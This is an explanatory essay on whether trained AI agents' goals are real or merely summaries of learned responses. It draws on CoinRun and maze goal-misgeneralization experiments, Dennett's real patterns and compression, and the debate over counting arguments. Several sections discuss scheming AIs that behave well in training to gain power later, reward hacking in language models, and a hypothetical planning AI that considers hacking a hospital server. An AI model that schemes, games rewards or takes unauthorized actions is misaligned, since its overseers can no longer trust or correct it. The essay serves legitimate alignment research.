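# Goal attribution as a summary of an AI system's learned responses

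## Two ways to describe what a trained agent has learned

Goal attribution means describing a system by an outcome it pursues. People describe each other and animals this way, and AI researchers do the same with software agents, which are programs that choose actions. For example, they might say that an agent that steers a game character to a coin "wants the coin". The agent can also be described more literally, by the many responses it learned in training. Certain patterns on the screen make it likely to press certain buttons, and a complete list of these patterns and presses would account for everything it does. On one view, the goal is simply shorthand for this list. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether that is so, and about whether the shorthand and the list could ever lead to different predictions of the agent's next action.

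The usual illustration is a program that learned to play a small video game and kept playing skilfully after researchers moved the prize.

### Policies, rewards and features

The program was trained with reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. The software acts in an environment, which returns the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the software so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. Training produces a policy, the rule that determines what an agent does given what it observes. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights.

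The game is CoinRun, which Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Stationary and moving obstacles between them kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. Software generates a practically unlimited supply of levels, so an agent gains little by memorizing particular ones.

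In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues analyzed a network that plays CoinRun. The network takes a single image of 64 by 64 pixels and has no memory of earlier images. It outputs an estimate of future reward and a probability for each of nine actions, from which the game draws the next one. They found features in the network, meaning properties of the input that the trained system detects and that affect its actions. Several were easy to name, such as a coin, a buzzsaw, an enemy moving right, and a long left-facing wall. To check that the buzzsaw feature mattered, they edited the weights to suppress it. The share of levels that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to enemies hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the share was 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, and even listing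 "buzzsaw" as a trigger is a simplification.

A system's training distribution is the range of situations it trains on and how often each occurs. Two policies that act alike in all of those situations earn the same reward, so which one the system learns depends on the network's design, the training algorithm and the random starting weights. In ordinary CoinRun, for example, a policy of getting the coin and a policy of getting to the right-hand end produce the same moves on every level.

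### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguished between the two in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they put the coin in random reachable places and tested the agents without further training. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, but they generally ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level.

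This is goal misgeneralization, a failure in which a system stays competent in new situations but appears to pursue an outcome other than the one it was trained for. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with a loss of competence. One agent in the paper earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization, skilfully following the new partner through the obstacles while collecting repeated penalties. The designers had specified the reward correctly in both this game and CoinRun, which rewarded the agent only for collecting coins.

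To test how firmly the CoinRun agent had learned to head for the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed at random in some fraction of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher fractions reduced it further. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) had presented an early version of the result on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter read the drop at 2% as about threefold.

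An agent that pays no attention to coins will still bump into some, so the researchers measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even the agent trained without any displaced coins touched the visible coin slightly more often than this baseline, so the coin may have had a slight influence on its path. Two replications suggest that the influence is very small. Shah and colleagues found that their agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an ordinary agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels and found that it got the displaced coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a script that only moved and jumped to the right. They thought the agent's skill at staying alive could explain the entire difference. Their company was promoting its own training method, which would look better if the ordinary agent did poorly,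 but their finding agrees with that of Shah and colleagues.

Behaviour that fits the goal "go to the end of the level" also roughly fits "move to the wall", because a tall wall marks the end of a CoinRun level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going, which favours "move right" over "move to the wall".

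Across 950 images, however, the network's estimate of future reward was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was in view. In the permeable-wall test, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall. The part of the network that chooses actions and the part that predicts reward had therefore learned to respond to different things, although both had learned from the same coin reward.

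An attempt to see how the network represents a displaced coin was less conclusive. jbkjr and Langosco applied the tools from *Understanding RL Vision* to levels with randomly placed coins. They found several features that mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground, instead of the single feature that had picked out coins in normal levels. Hilton pointed out in a comment that the network had trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the test levels differed from its training levels more than the experimenters had realized.

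### Cheese, lines and gems

The same 2022 paper reports two experiments in mazes. In one, an agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was moved elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position over a larger region during training helped, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

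In the other maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so position gave no cue to the target. At test, the maze contained a yellow gem, which matched the old target's colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n=102, excluding cases where the path to the gem led through the red line). The training reward doesn't determine which choice is correct, so choosing the gem is wrong only if the designer intended the agent to seek lines.

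Later work has revised both maze results more than the CoinRun result. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that the Langosco team had trained with cheese anywhere in a five-by-five area at the top right. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner fork. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so "it goes to the corner" is a poor summary of this network. Predicting from three distances (corner to cheese, and fork to cheese measured both in steps and in a straight line) raised accuracy to 82.4%. The straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, so cheese seemed to have its effect when it looked near. Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several goals depending on context. One could equally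 report the finding as a list of conditions under which the network turns toward the cheese or toward the corner.

Later experiments have given less support to the claim that the agent prefers yellow. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that shrinking the image to the agent's resolution made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained over 1,000 agents in it. Most of the first hundred still chose the yellow gem over a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line.

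Their explanation is that the network receives the image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. Which grid it uses is arbitrary and can change if it is retrained with a different random seed. Agents that relied on green would tend towards the green line, and agents that relied on red towards the gem. The data fit this only in part. An agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, and a few agents seemed to respond to shape.

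In the newest maze study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents on objects of various shapes and colours and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did. In 89.73% of pairs held back from the fitting, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often, so the agents' choices were fairly orderly. The earlier finding that agents generalize by colour therefore seems specific to one set-up, but the broader observation that trained agents consistently lean towards some objects they never met in training has held up.

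### How much variety training needs

The 2% figure from CoinRun does not carry over to other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built mazes and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and its stand-in require different behaviour. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training failed to teach the intended goal until that share reached about 10%, but about 1% was enough in a maze where the cheese was usually on a dish.

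They also proved that training can produce the wrong policy when only a small share of levels separates the two goals. Suppose the total reward on any level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels separates the goals. A policy that pursues the stand-in perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average shortfall is at most α. In practice, training stops within some ε of the best possible average. If α ≤ ε, it may stop at this policy. The theorem does not establish how likely this is, which depends on the network and the algorithm.

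Something similar happens in language models. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained small open models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the right answer was always option A. Every reward was correct. They then tested the models with the answers shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% right after training on shuffled answers, but about 26% right after training with the answer always at A, when it chose A 99% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Some models worked out the right number in writing and then picked A. Qwen2.5-3B did this on 66% of the test items according to a judging model, but on only 19% according to a mechanical check of the final number. Mishra and colleagues write both of a learned shortcut and of a policy that "pursues"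 answer position.

### One agent, two descriptions

The CoinRun agent can be described in the same two ways. A goal description presents an agent as wanting some outcome and doing what it takes to bring it about. We might say that the CoinRun agent wants to get as far to the right as it can, and that it jumps over saws and dodges enemies because they would stop it. On this description, it does not care about coins and touches them only by luck.

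A response description lists the features an agent responds to and the actions each one triggers. The full list would be very long, but a few made-up entries illustrate it. Open floor ahead makes "right" probable. A buzzsaw close by on the right makes "jump right" probable. When the character is in the air above an enemy, whichever direction clears the enemy becomes more probable. A coin away from the end wall has little or no effect on the odds. The list contains no reference to wanting, or to the end of the level as something to be reached.

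Both accounts fit what the experimenters saw, and the same evidence can correct both. After the tests with green lines, the claim that the maze agents "like yellow" needed revision, and so did the entry "yellow object: approach" in a list of triggers. The experimenters made modest claims when they spoke of goals. jbkjr and Langosco explained an agent's "behavioral objective" as its goal under the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour look like competent work on some task, not that the network represent a goal internally.

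There are three main answers to how the two descriptions relate. One is that they never compete, because the goal description merely abbreviates the response description, much as "the team played defensively" abbreviates a record of passes and tackles. Another is that they always compete, because they are rival explanations of the same behaviour, and accepting one for a given agent means rejecting the other. The third is that they agree on everything observed so far and compete only when someone extends them to new cases, such as a CoinRun level with a kind of hazard that never appeared in training.

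## Dennett's account of goals as patterns that compress behaviour

Daniel Dennett gave the best-known version of the idea that a goal is a short description of behaviour. He argued that beliefs and desires are patterns in what people do, and that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete list. Dennett was writing mainly about people, but his argument doesn't depend on the subject being human, and AI researchers have applied it to trained agents.

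### The three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the system's material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the system will behave as designed. For example, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance works only while the clock functions properly, so predicting what it will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires the physical stance.

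Someone taking the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants. As a rule of thumb, Dennett assumes that a system believes all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. This method seldom predicts a single action. A typical chess position has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, so assuming that the opponent wants to win rules out most moves but doesn't determine which one they will make.

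Asking what a trained agent ought to want can lead to wrong predictions. An observer who reasoned from the CoinRun agent's purpose would say that it ought to want the coin, and would predict its behaviour wrongly once the coin moved. But Dennett's final test is predictive success. A system has a belief or desire if the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief or desire. By this test, "it wants to go right" is the better attribution.

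One objection to Dennett's account is that it gives everything beliefs and desires. We could treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and it would behave as predicted. Dennett answers that we already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. He does accept a thermostat as a minimal case of something with beliefs and desires, and he sees no sharp line between it and us. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett found this too permissive, and would attribute a goal only where it unites episodes of behaviour that no single stimulus-response rule covers.

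Dennett also answered an objection from Robert Nozick. Martians who could predict everything we do from physics alone would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, so perhaps these exist only for observers with limited minds. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something objective. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, and still not see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Researchers who study a neural network are in a similar position, since they can calculate its every output from its weights. On Dennett's view, that ability does not make a goal description of the network false.

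### Bar codes and bit maps

Ten years later, Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offered a way to measure what the Martians would miss. It shows six pictures, or frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made all six. It alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along each row to form five black bars, then added random noise, more to some frames than to others. In one frame the bars are almost perfect, while another has so much noise that nobody could tell it from a random scatter.

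Dennett then considered how much information it takes to send a frame. A bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn, takes 900 bits for any frame. For the cleanest frame, the sender can use fewer bits by describing the bars and listing the few dots that don't fit them. This doesn't help with the noisiest frame, because listing the exceptions takes at least as many bits as describing the bars saves.

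The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is substantially shorter than the series itself. Dennett used this idea to define a real pattern. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody ever finds that description. A pattern can therefore exist without being easy to see. If we cut a moderately noisy frame into groups of four dots and write each group as a single symbol, the bars disappear from view, but the data and the shorter description are unchanged.

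For some purposes, we don't need an exact copy of a frame and can just say that it shows the bars with 25% noise. Two frames with different wrong dots then count as having the same pattern. A goal description with a stated error rate is the same kind of summary, since it leaves out which of the agent's moves didn't fit the goal.

### Jones, Brown and the chess player

Two people can find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has noticed some regularity in what Jones dismisses as noise, and so uses a more complicated pattern and allows for only 5% errors. Brown thinks this pattern is more real than Jones's. Jones replies that the simple pattern takes much less work, which leaves time for more bets, and that someone betting on an illusion would be broke. Dennett's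 view is that if both do better than chance, both patterns are real, and the choice between them depends on how much errors cost and how much effort the bettor can spare.

Dennett then has Brown and Jones interpret a person called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires mostly agree, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown is right, Jones can attribute his error to noise, as Brown did after wrongly predicting what Ella would order at dinner. Either account may be plainly wrong, which would become clear if its interpreter had to make enough far-fetched excuses for it. But if both accounts do well over the long run, and neither interpreter can learn anything from the other's successes, Dennett thinks that no deeper fact makes one of them the true account. So two goal descriptions of the same individual can both be good summaries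 and still disagree about a case that matters a great deal.

Dennett moves from dots to agents using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that John Horton Conway devised. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next step, and otherwise it will be off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid. Yet people who watch it soon start talking about objects, such as the glider, a group of five cells that travels diagonally, and the eater, which destroys gliders. Thinking in terms of these objects lets people make quick predictions, though these can fail if stray debris gets in the way.

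Gliders and eaters can serve as parts for a universal computer, so in principle someone could build a chess program on the grid. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would occupy about 10 trillion cells. One could predict the program's next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over a few hundred thousand steps, or by learning to read the arrangement as a chess position and looking for the best move. The second method takes vastly less computation, but its prediction could be wrong because the program may play badly.

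Nothing in this world is hidden, and where the two predictions differ, the one from the rule is right. Dennett still holds that the pattern of a player trying to win is real. He doesn't share Jerry Fodor's demand for a matching structure inside the brain, and he doesn't accept that such patterns have no causal power. For example, when a restaurant puts up a sign offering a free lunch, the number of people it draws depends much more on whether passers-by understand the sign than on its colour, and one can test that by varying each.

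### Counting the bits for an agent

*Real Patterns* has no worked example for an agent, so we construct one here. Suppose an agent in a maze has four possible actions, and we want to tell a colleague which action it took in each context on a numbered list that the colleague already has. Naming one of four actions takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so listing the actions takes 2 bits per context. Suppose that stating a goal, such as reaching the top right corner, takes 30 bits. If the agent always does what the goal requires, we can state the goal instead of listing the actions, and this is shorter when there are more than 15 contexts. For 100 contexts, the list takes 200 bits, so stating the goal saves 170 bits.

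Exceptions reduce the saving. Correcting one takes about 8.2 bits: log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to specify which of the 100 contexts it occurred in, and log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to specify which of the other three actions the agent took. With 20 exceptions, the goal and its corrections take about 195 bits, which is still less than the 200 bits needed to list every action. One more exception brings the total to about 203 bits, making the list shorter.

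This way of listing exceptions is wasteful, because it spends bits on the order of the list, which doesn't matter. If we instead state how many exceptions there are and then pick out the whole set at once, 20 exceptions bring the total to only about 137 bits, and the goal pays with up to 43. Dennett's frames need the better method too. The number of a dot between 1 and 900 takes 9.8 bits, so listing wrong dots one at a time costs more than the bit map once about a tenth of them are wrong. For a long series of two-way choices, the better method costs about

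H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per choice, where p is the error rate. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, this is 0.81 bits per dot, or about 730 bits for a frame, and the bars are worth describing after all.

Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 forking mazes, and listing whether the network chose the cheese or the corner in each takes about 5,000 bits. Always guessing "cheese" was wrong 28.6% of the time, so recording its errors takes about 4,300 bits, at H(p) bits per maze. The rule based on three distances was wrong 17.6% of the time, so recording its errors takes about 3,400 bits, plus the bits needed to state the rule. Stating it is unlikely to take anywhere near the 900 bits it saves. Both are real patterns by Dennett's definition, and Jones might still prefer the simpler one, "it goes for the cheese".

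### Who pays for the planner

The 30 bits cover only the name of the outcome. To work out an action from that name, our colleague also needs a model of the environment, which gives the result of each action in each context, and a planner, which finds actions that lead to the outcome. The calculation above assumes that the colleague already has both. That is reasonable when one person describes another, because we all know roughly how doors and corridors work and can ask what we would do ourselves.

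If the goal description must include the model and the planner, it may no longer be shorter than the list. Suppose the model and planner together take 5,000 bits, which brings the goal description to 5,030 bits. It is then shorter than the list only beyond 2,515 contexts, and at 100 contexts the list is much shorter. But many agents can share one model and one planner. If several agents are in the same maze, each with its own goal and each observed in 100 contexts, describing each agent's goal takes 170 fewer bits than listing its behaviour. With thirty agents, the total saving exceeds the 5,000 bits needed for the shared model and planner. This may be part of why goal descriptions seem so short, since people use the same planner for nearly everyone they meet.

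Conditional Kolmogorov complexity is a standard measure that makes such assumptions explicit. It is the length of the shortest program that produces some data when given certain other information as input. Suñé and Martínez (2021) base their criterion for real patterns on it. When the measure is applied to agents, a claim such as "this goal compresses the agent's behaviour" is incomplete unless it states what the receiver already knows.

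A response description also assumes some knowledge that it doesn't spell out. An entry such as "buzzsaw close by: jump" is useful only to someone who can recognize a buzzsaw. Unlike a bit map, a response description groups many contexts under one trigger, so it also compresses behaviour. Ten triggers at 12 bits each would take 120 bits, which is also less than the bit map's 200. Showing that a goal is shorter than the bit map therefore doesn't show that it is shorter than a good list of triggers, or that the agent lacks such a list.

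### Dependence on the language of description

All these figures depend on the language used to describe the behaviour. In a language with one short word for everything the CoinRun agent did during testing, that word would be the shortest description.

Dennett deals with a version of this in a footnote. We could name his six frames A to F and send just the letter. A letter takes far fewer than 900 bits, but a general system needs a name for every possible frame. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ of those, so the longest names need as many bits as the bit map. We therefore have to fix the language before we see the data, and it has to be able to describe any data we might get.

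Many languages still remain, but for those that can express any computation, a theorem limits how much the choice matters. One can write a translator between any two of them, so the shortest descriptions of the same data in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of a translator. This difference is negligible for a very long record. But a translator may take thousands of bits, and the maze agent's record took 200, so changing the language can reverse the result for short records.

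There is also no general method for computing the shortest description. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, therefore uses a measure that people can calculate for a chosen set of models:

total length = L(M) + L(D | M)

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to correct its errors. In a deliberately simplified example, he counts one bit per error and compares three models of the string 0110111001101110. Copying out the string takes 16 bits. Repeating 01 takes 2 bits and makes ten errors, for a total of 12. Repeating 01101111 takes 8 bits and makes two errors, for a total of 10, the lowest of the three. But a fourth model, repeating 01101110, would take 8 bits and make no errors. The best description is easy to miss even for 16 digits, so a claim that some goal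 is the best summary of an agent holds only against the alternatives that someone has tried. A single description shorter than the bit map is still enough to show that there is a pattern.

### From past behaviour to new situations

A summary of an agent's past behaviour may not predict what it will do next. This objection came up on the forum LessWrong in response to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post that applied Dennett's account to AI. The post recommended that researchers stop debating whether a system is an agent and ask how well the intentional stance models it. It also noted that the stance can fail when circumstances change, much as the design stance fails for a computer in liquid helium.

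Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, mostly agreed, but thought that the intentional stance could not support arguments about AI risk. Those arguments predict that an AI system will do something new after deployment that leads to human extinction, and people typically explain this by saying that the system has the wrong goal. But if having a goal only means that the intentional stance predicts the system's behaviour well, this explanation relies on a method of prediction that we have checked only in situations where nobody went extinct. Shah asked why the predictions should stay reliable in a situation where they include extinction. He thought the argument needed something else, such as details of the system's mechanism, extrapolation from observed trends, or an analysis of which policies training tends to produce.

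The reply was that we can also require the predictions to hold in new situations. Expecting this of a particular system requires further assumptions about how it works and how it learned. These would supplement the intentional stance, which would still define what we mean by an agent. Shah accepted this. Both sides therefore agree on the main point, that a goal's success in summarizing past behaviour is not by itself a reason to expect it to predict behaviour in unfamiliar conditions.

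Compression is formally linked to prediction through Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of a model given the data is proportional to P(M) × P(D | M), the model's prior probability times the probability of the data under that model. As Gładziejewski explains, if we choose code lengths so that each item takes −log₂ of its probability, the model with the shortest total length, counting both the model and the data encoded with it, is also the most probable. A goal that takes 10 fewer bits to state than an equally accurate rival is then 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as probable. But this holds only if our prior is sound, which here means that training tends to produce goals with short descriptions in our language.

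A shorter description of a goal may not predict behaviour better. In CoinRun, "get the coin" fits the agent's training behaviour as well as "get to the right-hand end" does, and it is shorter in English, but it predicted the wrong behaviour once the coin was moved.

### Whether compression shows that a goal is real

Some philosophers accept that patterns compress data but doubt that this settles what is real. Tyler Millhouse, a philosopher of science, argues in *Really Real Patterns* (2021) that it leaves out interpretation. He proposes that the more complex an interpretation a pattern requires, the less real it is likely to be. In its account of the paper, the Santa Fe Institute gave the example of a dead salmon that researchers put in a brain scanner. They found a signal that correlated with social perspective-taking, and meant the result as a warning to other neuroscientists.

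To see a chess game in the Game of Life, we need a scheme that maps streams of gliders onto chess moves. The scheme must be shorter than the record of the game, because otherwise we could find chess in almost any large arrangement of cells. For a CoinRun agent, the interpretation is short because we can directly observe its button presses and its position on the screen. With a language model, someone has to decide which sentences count as steps towards an outcome, which leaves more room for reading a goal into the text.

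Gładziejewski is closer to Dennett. He holds that how much a description compresses the data is a mathematical fact independent of the observer, while the choice among good compressions depends on the user's aims and limits. He also accepts that the patterns show only the structure of the data. A brain in a vat that received the same signals as you would find the same patterns, even though a computer produced the signals. Likewise, a huge table of stored moves and a program that plans ahead would show the same behavioural pattern if they always made the same moves, so anyone who thinks a real goal requires planning will need evidence other than that pattern.

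McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, rejects compression as a test of whether a pattern is real. He points out that any set of data is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder. Suppose some structure in the world produces the pattern that describes the data most economically. If the other causes at work change, a different pattern can become more economical, even though the structure still produces the first one. McAllister concludes that all patterns have an equal claim to be real. This seems a good argument against using compression to detect causes. It is weaker against Dennett, who never required each pattern to have its own cause. Dennett's definition also still excludes a great deal, since describing an arbitrary pattern and all its exceptions usually takes more bits than the bit map.

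James Ladyman and Don Ross give a stricter definition, which McAllister quotes. Roughly, a pattern is real only if it supports predictions and no more economical pattern makes it unnecessary. A maze agent's goal would then be real only if no more economical set of triggers predicted the same moves. McAllister objects that this definition allows at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason why there should be only one. The definition would also mean that Jones and Brown could not both be right.

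Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, puts less weight on how short a description is. He counts a pattern as real if theories that include it explain and predict well. Physicists treat a fluid as real because they could not in practice calculate its large-scale behaviour atom by atom, and because they can derive the equations for fluids from the physics of atoms. A goal that merely shortened the record of an agent's training would not meet this standard. "Move right" does somewhat better, because it also fits what the CoinRun agent did when researchers moved the coin and when they let the agent run through the end wall.

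## The claim that an AI's goals are only a summary of its heuristics

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) take a view close to Dennett's but state it more bluntly. They argue that an AI learns a large set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, which particular contexts activate. If some goal compactly explains the resulting behaviour, people may choose to say that the AI has that goal. Belrose and Pope call this view goal reductionism and write that "goal-talk is just a way of categorizing certain patterns of behavior". They contrast it with goal realism, the view that a goal is a real part of a system that comes before its behaviour and explains it.

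A goal realist thinks a goal of going right would be something inside the CoinRun agent's network that produces its responses, while a goal reductionist thinks "it wants to go right" is our name for the combined effect of those responses. Belrose and Pope count Dennett as a reductionist, but they put more weight than he does on the interpreter's decision. Dennett thinks the pattern in an agent's behavior is there whether or not anyone notices it.

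### The argument about scheming

Goal reductionism was one step in a longer argument about scheming. A scheming AI behaves well during training because it has worked out that this will help it gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) discusses a counting argument that training is likely to produce such an AI, other things equal. Very many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, that scheming deserves substantial probability unless we know of a reason training would avoid it.

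Belrose and Pope answer by showing that a parallel argument leads to a false conclusion. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that fit all the examples has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions get most other problems wrong. Counting the functions would lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, yet trained networks do learn to add. They argue that the mistake is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour any.

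The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to whatever does the explaining. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, we could then count goals without also counting behaviours, and the comparison with addition would not apply to the argument for scheming. Goal reductionism rules out this reply by making behaviour more basic than goals. In the EA Forum discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose explained that the attack on goal realism was a fallback against this reply. Readers who already reject the principle of indifference don't need the attack.

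Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected counting argument that gives simpler possibilities more weight. It correctly predicts that networks generalize, because there are more ways to build a network that computes a simple function than a complex one. Carlsmith replied that success on new addition problems is some evidence about which networks training favours, but does not yet show that training disfavours schemers. A schemer also generalizes in a sense, since it pursues the same goal during training and afterwards.

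Several teams have since tested AI systems for scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares this work to early research on ape language, which often failed to consider mundane explanations. Herb Terrace, for example, asked whether chimpanzees that seemed to form sentences had merely learned that signing rapidly for food or tickling got them the treat sooner.

### Goal slots

Goal realism is easiest to picture in a system with a goal slot, a component that stores the system's goal. The rest of the system models the world and works out how to achieve whatever goal is in the slot. A satnav works roughly like this. If you enter a new destination, it plans the new route as well as it planned the old one.

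Belrose and Pope don't expect training to produce such a design. Their first reason is that a network trained as a whole for one task usually does better than one assembled from separately trained, reusable modules. They also quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that an engine kept fully separate from its goal, so that it can serve any goal, has to store information that is useless for its current goal and can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. A CoinRun agent with a fully separate goal, for example, would have to be able to reach any spot on a level, even though every reward in training was at the right-hand end.

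Wentworth objected that a system trained as a whole can still turn out modular. Evolution shaped organisms as wholes, yet they have distinct organs. One of the essay's authors answered that the idea of modularity was too vague to be useful. Wentworth agreed that nobody had a good formal definition, but didn't think this made the idea confused, since every science began without formal definitions.

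Another commenter on LessWrong questioned Millidge's point about the resources a goal requires. A robot that plays chess on a physical board can ignore the grain of the wood and everything else irrelevant to chess, and still search for new ways to win, without being able to take up other goals. So Millidge's point is much weaker against a fixed goal that guides a search than against a goal that can be freely swapped for another.

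Carlsmith doesn't assume that AIs will have goal slots. In the report's section *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, he contrasts systems that divide neatly into a goal and an engine with systems whose apparent goals emerge from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires. He admits that the distinction is unclear and thinks it is a matter of degree, with humans somewhere in the middle. We can often do a decent job of an unfamiliar task once someone describes it, so we must have some reasoning ability that we can apply to new goals. But we also act on impulse, such as when we grab a cookie because we happened to walk past the jar.

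The kind of system that training produces may depend on the range of tasks. Carlsmith expects varied tasks to favour explicit reasoning about how to reach an outcome, and a narrow range of tasks that require speed to favour heuristics. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, but those instincts might fail with cryptocurrency. Since AI developers want systems that can do many things, he expects capable AIs to have a reasoning engine they can use for different purposes, along with many heuristics.

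If a network's values are entangled with its skills in this way, training can't turn it into a schemer by changing one small component. A schemer might also do worse at its tasks. In Carlsmith's example, an animal rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities will probably work less efficiently than someone who enjoys the job, because compassion interferes. Carlsmith therefore accepts much of the case against clean goal slots, but thinks that a messy system can still pursue goals well enough to be dangerous, as humans do.

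### Search as a short solution

Wentworth offered a reason to expect something like a goal slot. He argued that networks generalize because training favours solutions that compress the data, and that one such solution may be general-purpose search, the ability to take in any problem from a fairly broad class and solve it. Suppose a network has to find routes through a million mazes. It could learn a separate response for each kind of junction, or a procedure that works out a route to any given place. If the mazes are varied enough, the procedure may take up less of the network's capacity, and the place it is given then acts as a goal. An observer faces the same trade-off when deciding whether to describe the network as a planner.

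He added that search can also help solve the subproblems that arise during search. People solve a large new problem by breaking it into parts and applying the same problem-solving ability to each. A system that could do this would probably contain a search component that it could direct at different targets.

One of the essay's authors replied that nobody had rigorously defined search or shown that networks are biased towards it. The author suspected that any such bias would be harmless, and that a system could have either internal search or power-seeking without the other. Wentworth conceded that he had no definition or formal argument. He also tentatively doubted that internal search was a compressed solution for the networks of the time, and expected the danger to come mostly from future designs. He noted that language models could already search in a different way, by writing out the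 steps of a person thinking aloud. His argument therefore gives a reason why training might produce goal slots, but whether it does is an empirical question.

### The hospital that never operates

Even a system with an explicit internal objective may not behave as though it wants to achieve that objective. Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital that uses an AI to plan operations. The AI gets N possible plans from a language model, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. One could say its inner objective is to avoid lawsuits, but its behaviour also depends on which plans the language model tends to generate.

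Suppose one suggestion in a trillion involves hacking the hospital's server. If the AI considers 1,000 plans per operation, it will consider such a plan about once in a billion operations, no matter how highly the classifier might score it.

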